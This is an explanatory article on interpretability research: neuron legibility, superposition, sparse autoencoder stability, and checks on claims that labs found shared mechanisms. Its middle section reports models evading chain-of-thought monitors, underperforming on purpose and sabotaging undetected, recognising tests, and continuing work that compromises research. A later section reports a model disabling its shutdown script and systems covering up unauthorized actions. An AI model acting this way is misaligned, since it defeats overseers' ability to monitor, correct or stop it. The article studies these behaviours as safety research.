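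This doesn't mean that neurons became fifty times cleaner in three years, because OpenAI's project studied GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, with weaker tools and a different criterion. OpenAI scored a written explanation by how well it predicted a neuron's activity, while Cammarata counts how many jobs a neuron has. He describes a neuron that is strongly active for the *Titanic* and weakly active for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The label "the *Titanic*" would predict little of the weak activity, so the same neuron could do badly on OpenAI's 2023 test and still count as having one main job.

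Cammarata acknowledges that his percentage depends on how much weak activity is counted and on what counts as a single job, for example whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. In the sets he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activity is counted, but these samples are small. The tools also make mistakes. One reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

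### The case against superposition

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might find no connection between the things it detects.

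Superposition predicts a different kind of mixture. A network with more features than neurons would put unrelated features on the same neuron because they don't interfere with each other. The grouping would be nearly arbitrary, so a researcher who knew one of a neuron's features could infer almost nothing about the others.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier whose messy neurons had helped convince him and many others that superposition was real. Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When he added architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Since the network was no larger, a shortage of neurons can't have been the main problem.

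Cammarata also reinterprets the example that introduced the phenomenon. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way.

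He trained the improved image model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range, and it was broadly legible at every size. The neurons didn't become much cleaner as the model grew, but the concepts they represented became more specific. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large version had neurons for specific cars. He reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a companion paper.

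Almost any two topics can be linked by a chain of associations, so a judge who expects to find offshoots may see them everywhere. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training, which is better evidence than a plausible explanation of a neuron after training. A blind control would be better still. Judges could examine a mix of real and fake neurons without knowing which were which. Each fake would combine texts that activate two different neurons. If the judges often found a common theme in the fakes, the criterion would be too lenient.

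The other problem is that the residual stream can have superposition even if every neuron has a single clear meaning. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition in terms of directions, and a large model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions that the neurons write can't all be at right angles to one another. An audit of what neurons respond to doesn't measure how much trouble this overlap causes.

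Interpretable neurons can also be less informative than they sound. In *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory test on Gemma 2 2B, the experimenter steered neurons directly, without an SAE. Many had a recognisable role, such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic words, but no clean meaning. Such a neuron might well count as having one job, but a researcher couldn't learn from it what the model is thinking about.

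### Two arguments that ordinary networks are tangled

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI considered ordinary transformers too entangled to take apart easily, so they trained new ones in which most weights are zero and each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, 2025). They then removed every part that a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark in Python code. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and they often contained neurons that represented natural concepts.

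Making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability, but making the models larger improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability. Size therefore helped here, but only within a design that enforces order. The team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

These results conflict with Cammarata's less than it first appears. His percentages describe what neurons respond to, while OpenAI's team measured the size of the circuits connecting them. A neuron can have an obvious function and still receive input from so many others, thousands in some cases, that it may be impossible to trace how it performs that function.

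Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that good performance implies good internal structure. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. Others learned to reproduce the same pictures through gradient descent, the standard training method. The two kinds of network drew almost identical pictures but had different internal structures. Changing a single weight in the bred skull network could open or close the mouth, while changing a weight in the trained one tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a face.

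They call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that large models may have the same defect and that scaling could hide it by improving the output. This remains a conjecture. Language models may favour shared parts because they have to generalise constantly, whereas a network that draws one picture never has to handle an unfamiliar input.

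A neuron audit could miss fracture. If a model had one clear neuron for adding prices and another for adding dates, both would pass the audit, even though the model had learned addition twice. Claude Haiku 3.5 has a feature that adds 6 and 9 both in sums and in journal citations. This is slight evidence against fracture, since it concerns only one operation in one model.

The dispute is far from settled, and many researchers still build tools for untangling models. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring models' internals, lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and OLMo 3. Goodfire itself lists a 2025 paper by Gorton and Lewis titled *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

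### What size and post-training change in Claude

There is less evidence about whether concepts become more abstract as models grow. Haiku 3.5 shared more features between languages than a smaller Claude model did, which suggests that its concepts depended less on wording. In Cammarata's image models, however, concepts became more specific with size. Both can be true because a larger model has room for more concepts of every kind, so there may be no single trend.

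The J-space allows a more direct comparison of reasoning without words across model sizes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that larger Claude models tend to have more control over the contents of their J-space. When the researchers told a model to think about a concept, do a sum or count the characters in a line, the target appeared in the J-lens more often in larger models.

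For concepts and sums, a trial counted as a success if the target reached the top of the list at any layer and position. The team sampled 25 evenly spaced layers from each model, so deeper models did not benefit from having more layers to search. Priming is a more serious problem, because larger models may be better at directing their thoughts or may just be more strongly affected by the mention of a concept.

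Swapping intermediate concepts worked more often in Sonnet 4.5 than in Haiku 4.5, but no more often in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, so the success rate didn't rise steadily with model size.

In another experiment in the same work, the researchers asked models to describe their stream of consciousness while removing the ten most active J-lens vectors in the first third of the layers where the J-space operates. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote coherently, but their language became more mechanical and detached. Other changes of the same size had little effect. The same shift in style occurred when the models described another person's experience, such as opening a letter after years of silence, so the effect isn't specific to how Claude talks about itself. The smaller Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed.

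One interpretation is that larger models keep the J-space more separate from the processes that produce fluent text. But removing ten directions may just have damaged Haiku more, because a smaller model's activations presumably have fewer dimensions and so lose a larger share of them.

Comparing an assistant with its own base model holds size constant. The team found that post-training gives the J-space the assistant's point of view. Reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear there while the assistant is still reading the user's message. The assistant also seems to monitor its own behaviour. "Fictional" appears when it plays a character other than Claude, "BUT" when researchers have started its answer in a way that goes against its preferences, and "damn" when it fails to suppress a thought.

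The researchers also used training to put particular content into the J-space. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but didn't directly train its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations. Its behaviour in those conversations improved anyway, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Removing these representations undid most of the improvement.

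Post-training therefore changes what the J-space contains, but this is weak evidence about whether those contents are more orderly. Post-training also makes it harder to compare Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, because any difference between them could come from how Anthropic trained the assistant character. Anthropic also doesn't publish the sizes of these models.

### Unspoken reasoning in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

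Current models usually write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says this monitoring works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, which The Stack quotes, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower monitorability at most output lengths.

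Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This makes sense because a model that doesn't write its plan down, either plainly or in coded form, has to work it out in its activations, where there is less room for long chains of steps.

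OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the graders relied partly on the chain of thought, Astra revealing less there could partly explain the drop.

The architecture may also play a part. According to Fortune (2026), Astra loops activations through the same layers, a design called recurrent depth, so part of its reasoning is not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that The Information's original report had caused undue alarm and that the company had put limits on the looped design.

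Looping lets a model do more reasoning before it has to write anything down. Solving (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, takes three steps, and each has to finish before the next can begin. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has 48 layers and needs ten for each step. One pass through the layers has room for four steps, and four passes have room for 19. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the model stores the intermediate result, 21, in one clean neuron or in a pattern across thousands of messy ones.

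The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), measures how often the model's recognition of a test was connected to its behavior. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether the internal readouts showed a connection between this recognition and something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold for a connection to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

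The definition doesn't require the model to leave its suspicion unstated, so the 43% figure doesn't measure wordless reasoning in general. It also doesn't measure how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour or in which direction, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2, but didn't consider them strong enough to undermine its safety case.

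Covert behaviour is different from wordless reasoning. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes tests in which an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had to continue work that already contained small steps to compromise research. An early version actively continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview did so, its output was much more likely to be unfaithful to its chain of thought. Because the model had written out both, a monitor that read them could in principle have noticed the mismatch.

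These findings are about what models can do without writing it down and what they can keep out of their text. Such abilities could grow because a model has more layers or loops, because training has given it more control over its wording, or because its representations have become better organised. None of the tests measured how organised the representations were. Reasoning that disappears from the text can still be visible in the activations, since Wang and Reid could read unspoken concepts in two smaller looped models. If Cammarata is right about clean neurons, that reasoning may be easier to find than many researchers feared.

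### What a clean test would need

To test whether size makes representations more orderly, researchers would have to vary model size and keep as much else as possible the same. The models should come from one family trained on the same data, such as Pythia, which has versions from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout training. A larger model also predicts better after the same amount of training, so researchers could use the checkpoints to compare models both after equal training and at equal prediction accuracy. This would separate the effect of size from that of having learned more.

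Researchers would also need to choose one tool and one criterion in advance and use judges who don't know which model a neuron came from. The samples would have to be fairly large. If judges examine 200 neurons per model and find that about 90% have one main function, the difference between two models has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so they would usually miss a real difference of 2 points. Detecting it reasonably reliably would take several thousand neurons per model.

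Abstraction and silent reasoning need their own measurements. To measure abstraction, researchers could count how many of a model's internal features are active for both a text and its translation, at each model size. To test silent reasoning, they could swap intermediate concepts, using only questions that every model in the family answers correctly, because a larger model might otherwise score higher by knowing more. Running the same tests on the base and assistant versions of each model would show how much post-training contributes.

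*JLence*, an informal reproduction of the J-lens experiments on a single Mac, already has part of this design. It applies the same code to Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and to Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion, and its Jacobians match direct numerical estimates within about 1 to 2%. With only two sizes per family, it can find a difference but can't establish a trend. Adding more sizes and checkpoints to such a project would be an easy way to start.

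## How groups can agree without having found a shared mechanism

Running the same code on several models, as the JLence project does, makes the results easier to compare. But a flaw in that code affects the results for every model in the same way, so they may match even when the models differ. Results can also agree because a tool returns readable features from any network, because one behaviour fits several explanations, or because groups share data, software and staff. Simple controls can rule out some of these causes, but not all.

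### Readable features in networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs a trained model to produce readable features. They gave Pythia models random parameters and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then wrote a label for each feature, and they scored the label by how well it predicted where the feature would be active. Features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained models, and standard measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar.

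The likely reason is that the text has structure before any network processes it. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still assigns each token a different vector, which the residual stream carries forward. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that activates on the token "whale". The label "the word 'whale'" will predict that feature's activity almost perfectly, although the network has no concept of a whale.

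Trained and random models differ more in how abstract their features are. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring this, for example by the variety of tokens on which a feature is active. Entropy is a natural measure of variety:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's activity that falls on each token. A feature that is active only on "whale" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that is equally active on the names of eight sea animals has an entropy of 3 bits. Features in a random model tend to follow single tokens, while a trained model also has features for what different tokens have in common. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature represents something tokens have in common, because a feature that is active at random also has high entropy.

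Several of the findings that labs share are very unlikely to appear in a network with random weights. Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, has features for smallness that are active in English, French and Chinese, and a random network would not be expected to treat "small" and "petit" alike. But a feature for a closing bracket might appear in any network that reads brackets. If two labs both report one, their agreement is little evidence of a shared learned mechanism until they check a random network for the same feature.

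Similarity scores need the same control. Correcting them for chance doesn't remove the resemblance between two untrained networks that read the same text.

### The same model with a different random seed

SAE training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared as few as 30% of their features. If an SAE recovered the model's own features, changing the seed shouldn't change which features it finds.

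Groups can agree on a region of activation space but not on the features in it, because different sets of directions can describe the same region. In two dimensions, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Any point in the plane is a weighted sum of either pair, if we ignore the rule that SAE feature activations can't be negative.

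Subspaces seem to recur even when single features do not. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that unstable features, which change with the random seed, cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. These features also contributed little to reconstruction. Lan and colleagues (2024) found that the spaces formed by sparse autoencoder features are similar across different language models. Two groups studying the same pair of models could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one compares subspaces and the other compares single features.

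#### More data helps, but only for some measures

Ghosh and colleagues tested how much data an SAE needs by training SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, and comparing them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts, but the features needed much more data to stabilize. For one type of SAE on Gemma, only 2% of features had a strict one-to-one match in the reference SAE after 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million.

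Label scores, by contrast, rose or fell with more data depending on the type of SAE, and in several settings the SAEs with less data scored higher. As with the random transformers, a feature can have a good label even if another SAE wouldn't find it.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it. One condition is that the best solution is unique, apart from the order of the features. In the example with the plane, this condition fails if both pairs of directions achieve the same loss, and then no amount of data would make the two SAEs agree.

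#### Which features recur

Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds. Instead of penalising activity, these SAEs keep only the k most active features for each token and set the rest to zero. The team called a feature stable if both of the other SAEs had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The results after one billion tokens depended heavily on k:

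| Active features per token (k) | Features active often enough to measure | Stable features, out of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

An activation in this model has 512 dimensions, so with k = 256 the SAE uses half that many features per token. That is barely sparse, and there are presumably many equally good ways to divide up the activation. Unused features explain only part of the drop, since only about 16% of the active features were stable.

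The 64% can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 30%. Paulo and Belrose used Llama, a far larger model than Pythia, and required one-to-one matches, while Lim and colleagues let several features match the same one. All the SAEs for Pythia also received the data in the same order, which probably made their features more alike.

Features with many close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. This measure of crowding predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature was active. The team had expected isolated features to be the most stable, because every SAE would have to find them, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every SAE has to represent in detail, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting values.

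A simpler explanation would be that crowded features match some nearby direction instead of their true counterpart. A threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45°, so in the example with the plane, the direction (0.71, 0.71) would count as a match for (1, 0). To check this, the team compared when matched features were active. They were active on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The team also rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal arrangement but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no feature reached the threshold, and crowding predicted nothing.

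Crowding was also the best single predictor on GPT-2 small. A predictor trained on Pythia reached an AUROC of 0.772 there after the team rescaled its inputs, but only 0.414, worse than chance, when they kept Pythia's scale.

Seed dependence matters more for claims about how many features two models share than for claims about a single feature. Steering with OpenAI's toxic persona feature changed GPT-4o's behaviour, and that result would stand even if another SAE divided the same region differently. Claims about shared features need a baseline from two SAEs trained on the same model, because without one a low match between models can look like disagreement. If the two SAEs match on 30% of features, then a 25% match between two models is close to the most this method can show.

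### Several explanations for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an explanation of a network is unique. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could search through the possible explanations. They found that many different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour alone, and that one such part could have several interpretations. When they instead started with algorithms and looked for them in the network, they could match several algorithms to the same network, and one algorithm to several places in it.

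Exclusive or, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two internal units, u and v:

| Inputs | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A logical explanation is that u means "at least one input is 1", v means "both are 1", and the network outputs 1 when u is true and v isn't. An arithmetical explanation is that u + v counts the ones, and the network outputs 1 when the count is 1. Both explanations match the network's output for every input, and they also make the same predictions if a researcher copies u and v together from one run to another.

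To tell the logical explanation from the arithmetical one, researchers have to set u to 0 and v to 1. The output should be 0 if the logical explanation is right and 1 if the arithmetical one is. But no input produces this state, because v is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and u is 1 whenever at least one is. The test shows how the network reacts to an impossible state, so researchers have to argue separately that this reveals what it does in ordinary use. The test for whether a model adds by angles or by a table has the same problem, because an angle halfway between two digits doesn't represent any digit.

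Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that all explanations are worthless. If researchers only want to predict and control a model, several different explanations may be good enough. But the fact that two labs' explanations both work isn't enough to show that the labs found the same mechanism.

#### A map that does the work itself

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network follows an algorithm. The researcher chooses a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, changes a variable, translates the result back into an activation and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm. In its experiments, even language models with random parameters, which can't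 do the task, passed.

Suppose a layer stores the inputs to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 but hasn't added anything yet. A complicated map applied to the activation can add 4 and 17 itself, so the researcher finds 21 even though the layer hasn't computed it. When the researcher replaces 21 with 63, the map translates this back into an activation with different inputs, such as 46 and 17. Later layers then output 133, just as they would if the network had stored the sum and the researcher had changed it.

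Two groups with maps like this could find the same algorithm in any two models. Using a linear map makes this much harder, because a linear map can't do the computation itself unless the computation is linear. A sum is linear, so even a linear probe could read 21 from a layer that stores only 4 and 17 along suitable directions. The J-lens and the rotation between monolingual models are both linear. But restricting the map assumes something about how networks store information, and the circular codes for weekdays show that single directions aren't always enough. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because causal abstraction needs the restriction but gives no grounds for it.

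Researchers can at least fit the map on some examples and test it on others, then repeat this on a random network, using the same kind of map and the same amount of data. If the map also works on the random network, it is too powerful.

### Groups that share data, tools and people

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which can give them similar internal patterns. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama both took most of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In Fu and colleagues' work on numbers, the periodic patterns appear even in counts of how often numbers occur. The monolingual models are the best control so far because they learned from separate texts, though a translation and its original still describe the same world.

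Companies also train models on the output of other models. DeepSeek published versions of Qwen and Llama that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B to imitate a larger model's predictions, so the Gemma pair in Chen and colleagues' transfer experiments shared this training method as well as a tokenizer and a dataset. If such models share a representation with each other or with their teacher, it may have come from the teacher.

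In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pick up another model's trait from text that seems unrelated to it. A model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. This generally failed when the two models had different base models. Traits copied between unrelated models therefore probably depend more on the visible content of the text, which is easier to search for.

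Shared architecture is another cause of agreement. Nearly all of these models are transformers, and even Qwen 3.6, which replaces most attention layers, keeps the residual stream. Researchers can test whether architecture matters by training a different one on the same text. Fu and colleagues did this with an LSTM and could not read the units digit of numbers from its internal representations, so the transformers' agreement on that feature doesn't come from the text alone.

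#### Common tools and colleagues

Tools spread quickly because researchers publish them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released natural language autoencoders for open models, along with the training code. Ayonrinde and Lindsey borrowed part of the J++ lens from a post about the R-lens on the forum LessWrong, and published code, lenses and a demonstration on Qwen 3.6 27B, which both Nanda's team and Wang and Reid had used. This openness makes errors easier to find. But the J-lens, R-lens and J++ lens are variants of one method, so agreement between them is more like repeating a measurement than like different methods reaching the same result.

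Researchers also collaborate across groups and move between them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has co-authors from several groups, including Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, Max Tegmark of MIT, and David Bau of Northeastern University. Bilal Chughtai was at Apollo Research at the time, and by the end of that year he had co-authored a strategy statement by Google DeepMind's team. Subhash Kantamneni studied addition at MIT and then became a lead author on Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders. Dan Mossing worked on the toxic persona study at OpenAI before contributing to the same Anthropic project.

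Groups with such links tend to learn the same methods, ask the same questions and expect the same answers, so confirmation from a group that works differently is stronger evidence. The links don't make a result wrong, and a former colleague may be best placed to find a mistake.

#### Results that nobody publishes

Suppose 20 groups look for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of finding it by accident. The chance that at least two of them do is 26%. If two do and only they publish, readers see two groups that seem to confirm each other and don't hear about the other 18.

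This problem is inherently hard to document. Some negative results become public, but often informally. Individuals outside the labs reported that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 and that Llama 3.1 405B never detected an injected thought. When Nanda's team announced a change of direction in 2025, a reader thanked him and said that most people "pivot quietly".

Researchers also select which examples to publish, as Anthropic did with its attribution graphs. Anthropic reported how often the graphs gave satisfying insight, which helps readers judge the examples. A group that looks for a matching example in another model should likewise report how many prompts it tried.

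### Features that are readable but add little

Even if several labs find the same feature, it may be no more useful than a simple probe. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and published negative results in March 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team went wrong by measuring progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of features, without knowing how much accuracy any practical purpose would require.

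The team learned more from specific tasks. Classifiers built from a few SAE features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes. The team had predicted they would, because readable features should represent the concept rather than accidental details of the training examples. SAEs also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model.

In Anthropic's alignment tests before release, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model was also much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that SAE features did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work to find cleaner directions.

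Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside a model to explain its behavior. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Judging by its written reasoning, the model seemed confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated clearly in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

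#### Replies from people who use SAEs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept much of this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They think the negative results concern tasks where the researcher already knows what to look for. A probe has an obvious advantage when the concept is known and there are labelled examples, but an SAE is useful when nobody knows which concept matters.

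Nanda's team largely agrees. It reduced its work on SAEs because the results didn't justify how much the field was investing in them, but it still considers them powerful for finding unexpected things, such as a hidden goal or a model's representation of which people and places it can recall facts about. The toxic persona feature is another example, since OpenAI's researchers found it without setting out to look for one. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, introduced a new kind of SAE and called SAEs a valuable tool.

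Cammarata objects that SAE users study a second network and usually ignore the original, and would replace the SAE with the model's own neurons. Nanda's team would instead use whatever simple method works.

For claims of convergence, it matters whether an SAE was used to find a concept or to act on one. Discovery is the best-supported use of SAEs, but seed dependence and generous labels can also do the most harm there, because nobody has an independent definition of the concept. A sensible procedure is to find a candidate with an SAE, collect new examples of the concept, fit a probe to them and check whether the probe agrees with the SAE.

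#### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models in favour of what they call pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. The team doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time, and its members disagree about how much undirected basic research the field needs.

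*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the new standard favors the wrong research. Research on a model's internals is expensive and has to compete with methods that only read its output, so the work that survives will be whatever beats those methods, whether or not it explains the model. The post argues that natural language autoencoders fail both as explanations and as practical tools, because one can't trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the explanation may be invented. The criticism of them as explanations is fair, but they helped auditors win the game with the hidden motive much more often, so they don't fail as practical tools.

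A year later, Anthropic described a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of detail. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor from its text. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

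The two teams didn't reach their conclusions separately. Lindsey, Batson, Gurnee and Ameisen all commented on drafts of Google DeepMind's statement, which compares that team's approach with Lindsey's. He explores more freely and finds measurable tasks useful mainly as a final check.

These changes may affect how strongly future agreement between groups supports a shared mechanism. Teams that compare their methods with simple baselines will publish fewer features that add nothing to those baselines. But if several labs look for a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, they are likely to find signals of it in several models. Fewer people may be working out whether the same mechanism produces those signals.

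### A checklist for claims of convergence

1. Did the researchers run the same analysis on a network with random parameters, and what did they find there?
2. How well does the method agree with itself on one model, using another seed or another sample of text?
3. How complicated is the map between the models, or between a model and the algorithm? Did it work on examples that played no part in fitting it?
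4. Did each group change the representation and compare the effect with that of an equally large random change?
5. Which rival explanation did the experiments rule out? If two explanations predict the same results, the groups may have found different mechanisms.
6. What do the models have in common besides the finding, such as training text, a teacher model or an architecture?
7. Did the second group use a different tool, or only the first group's code?
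8. How many models, prompts and concepts did each group try, and how many failed?
9. Does the feature do anything that a probe, a plain steering vector or a careful reading of the transcript can't?
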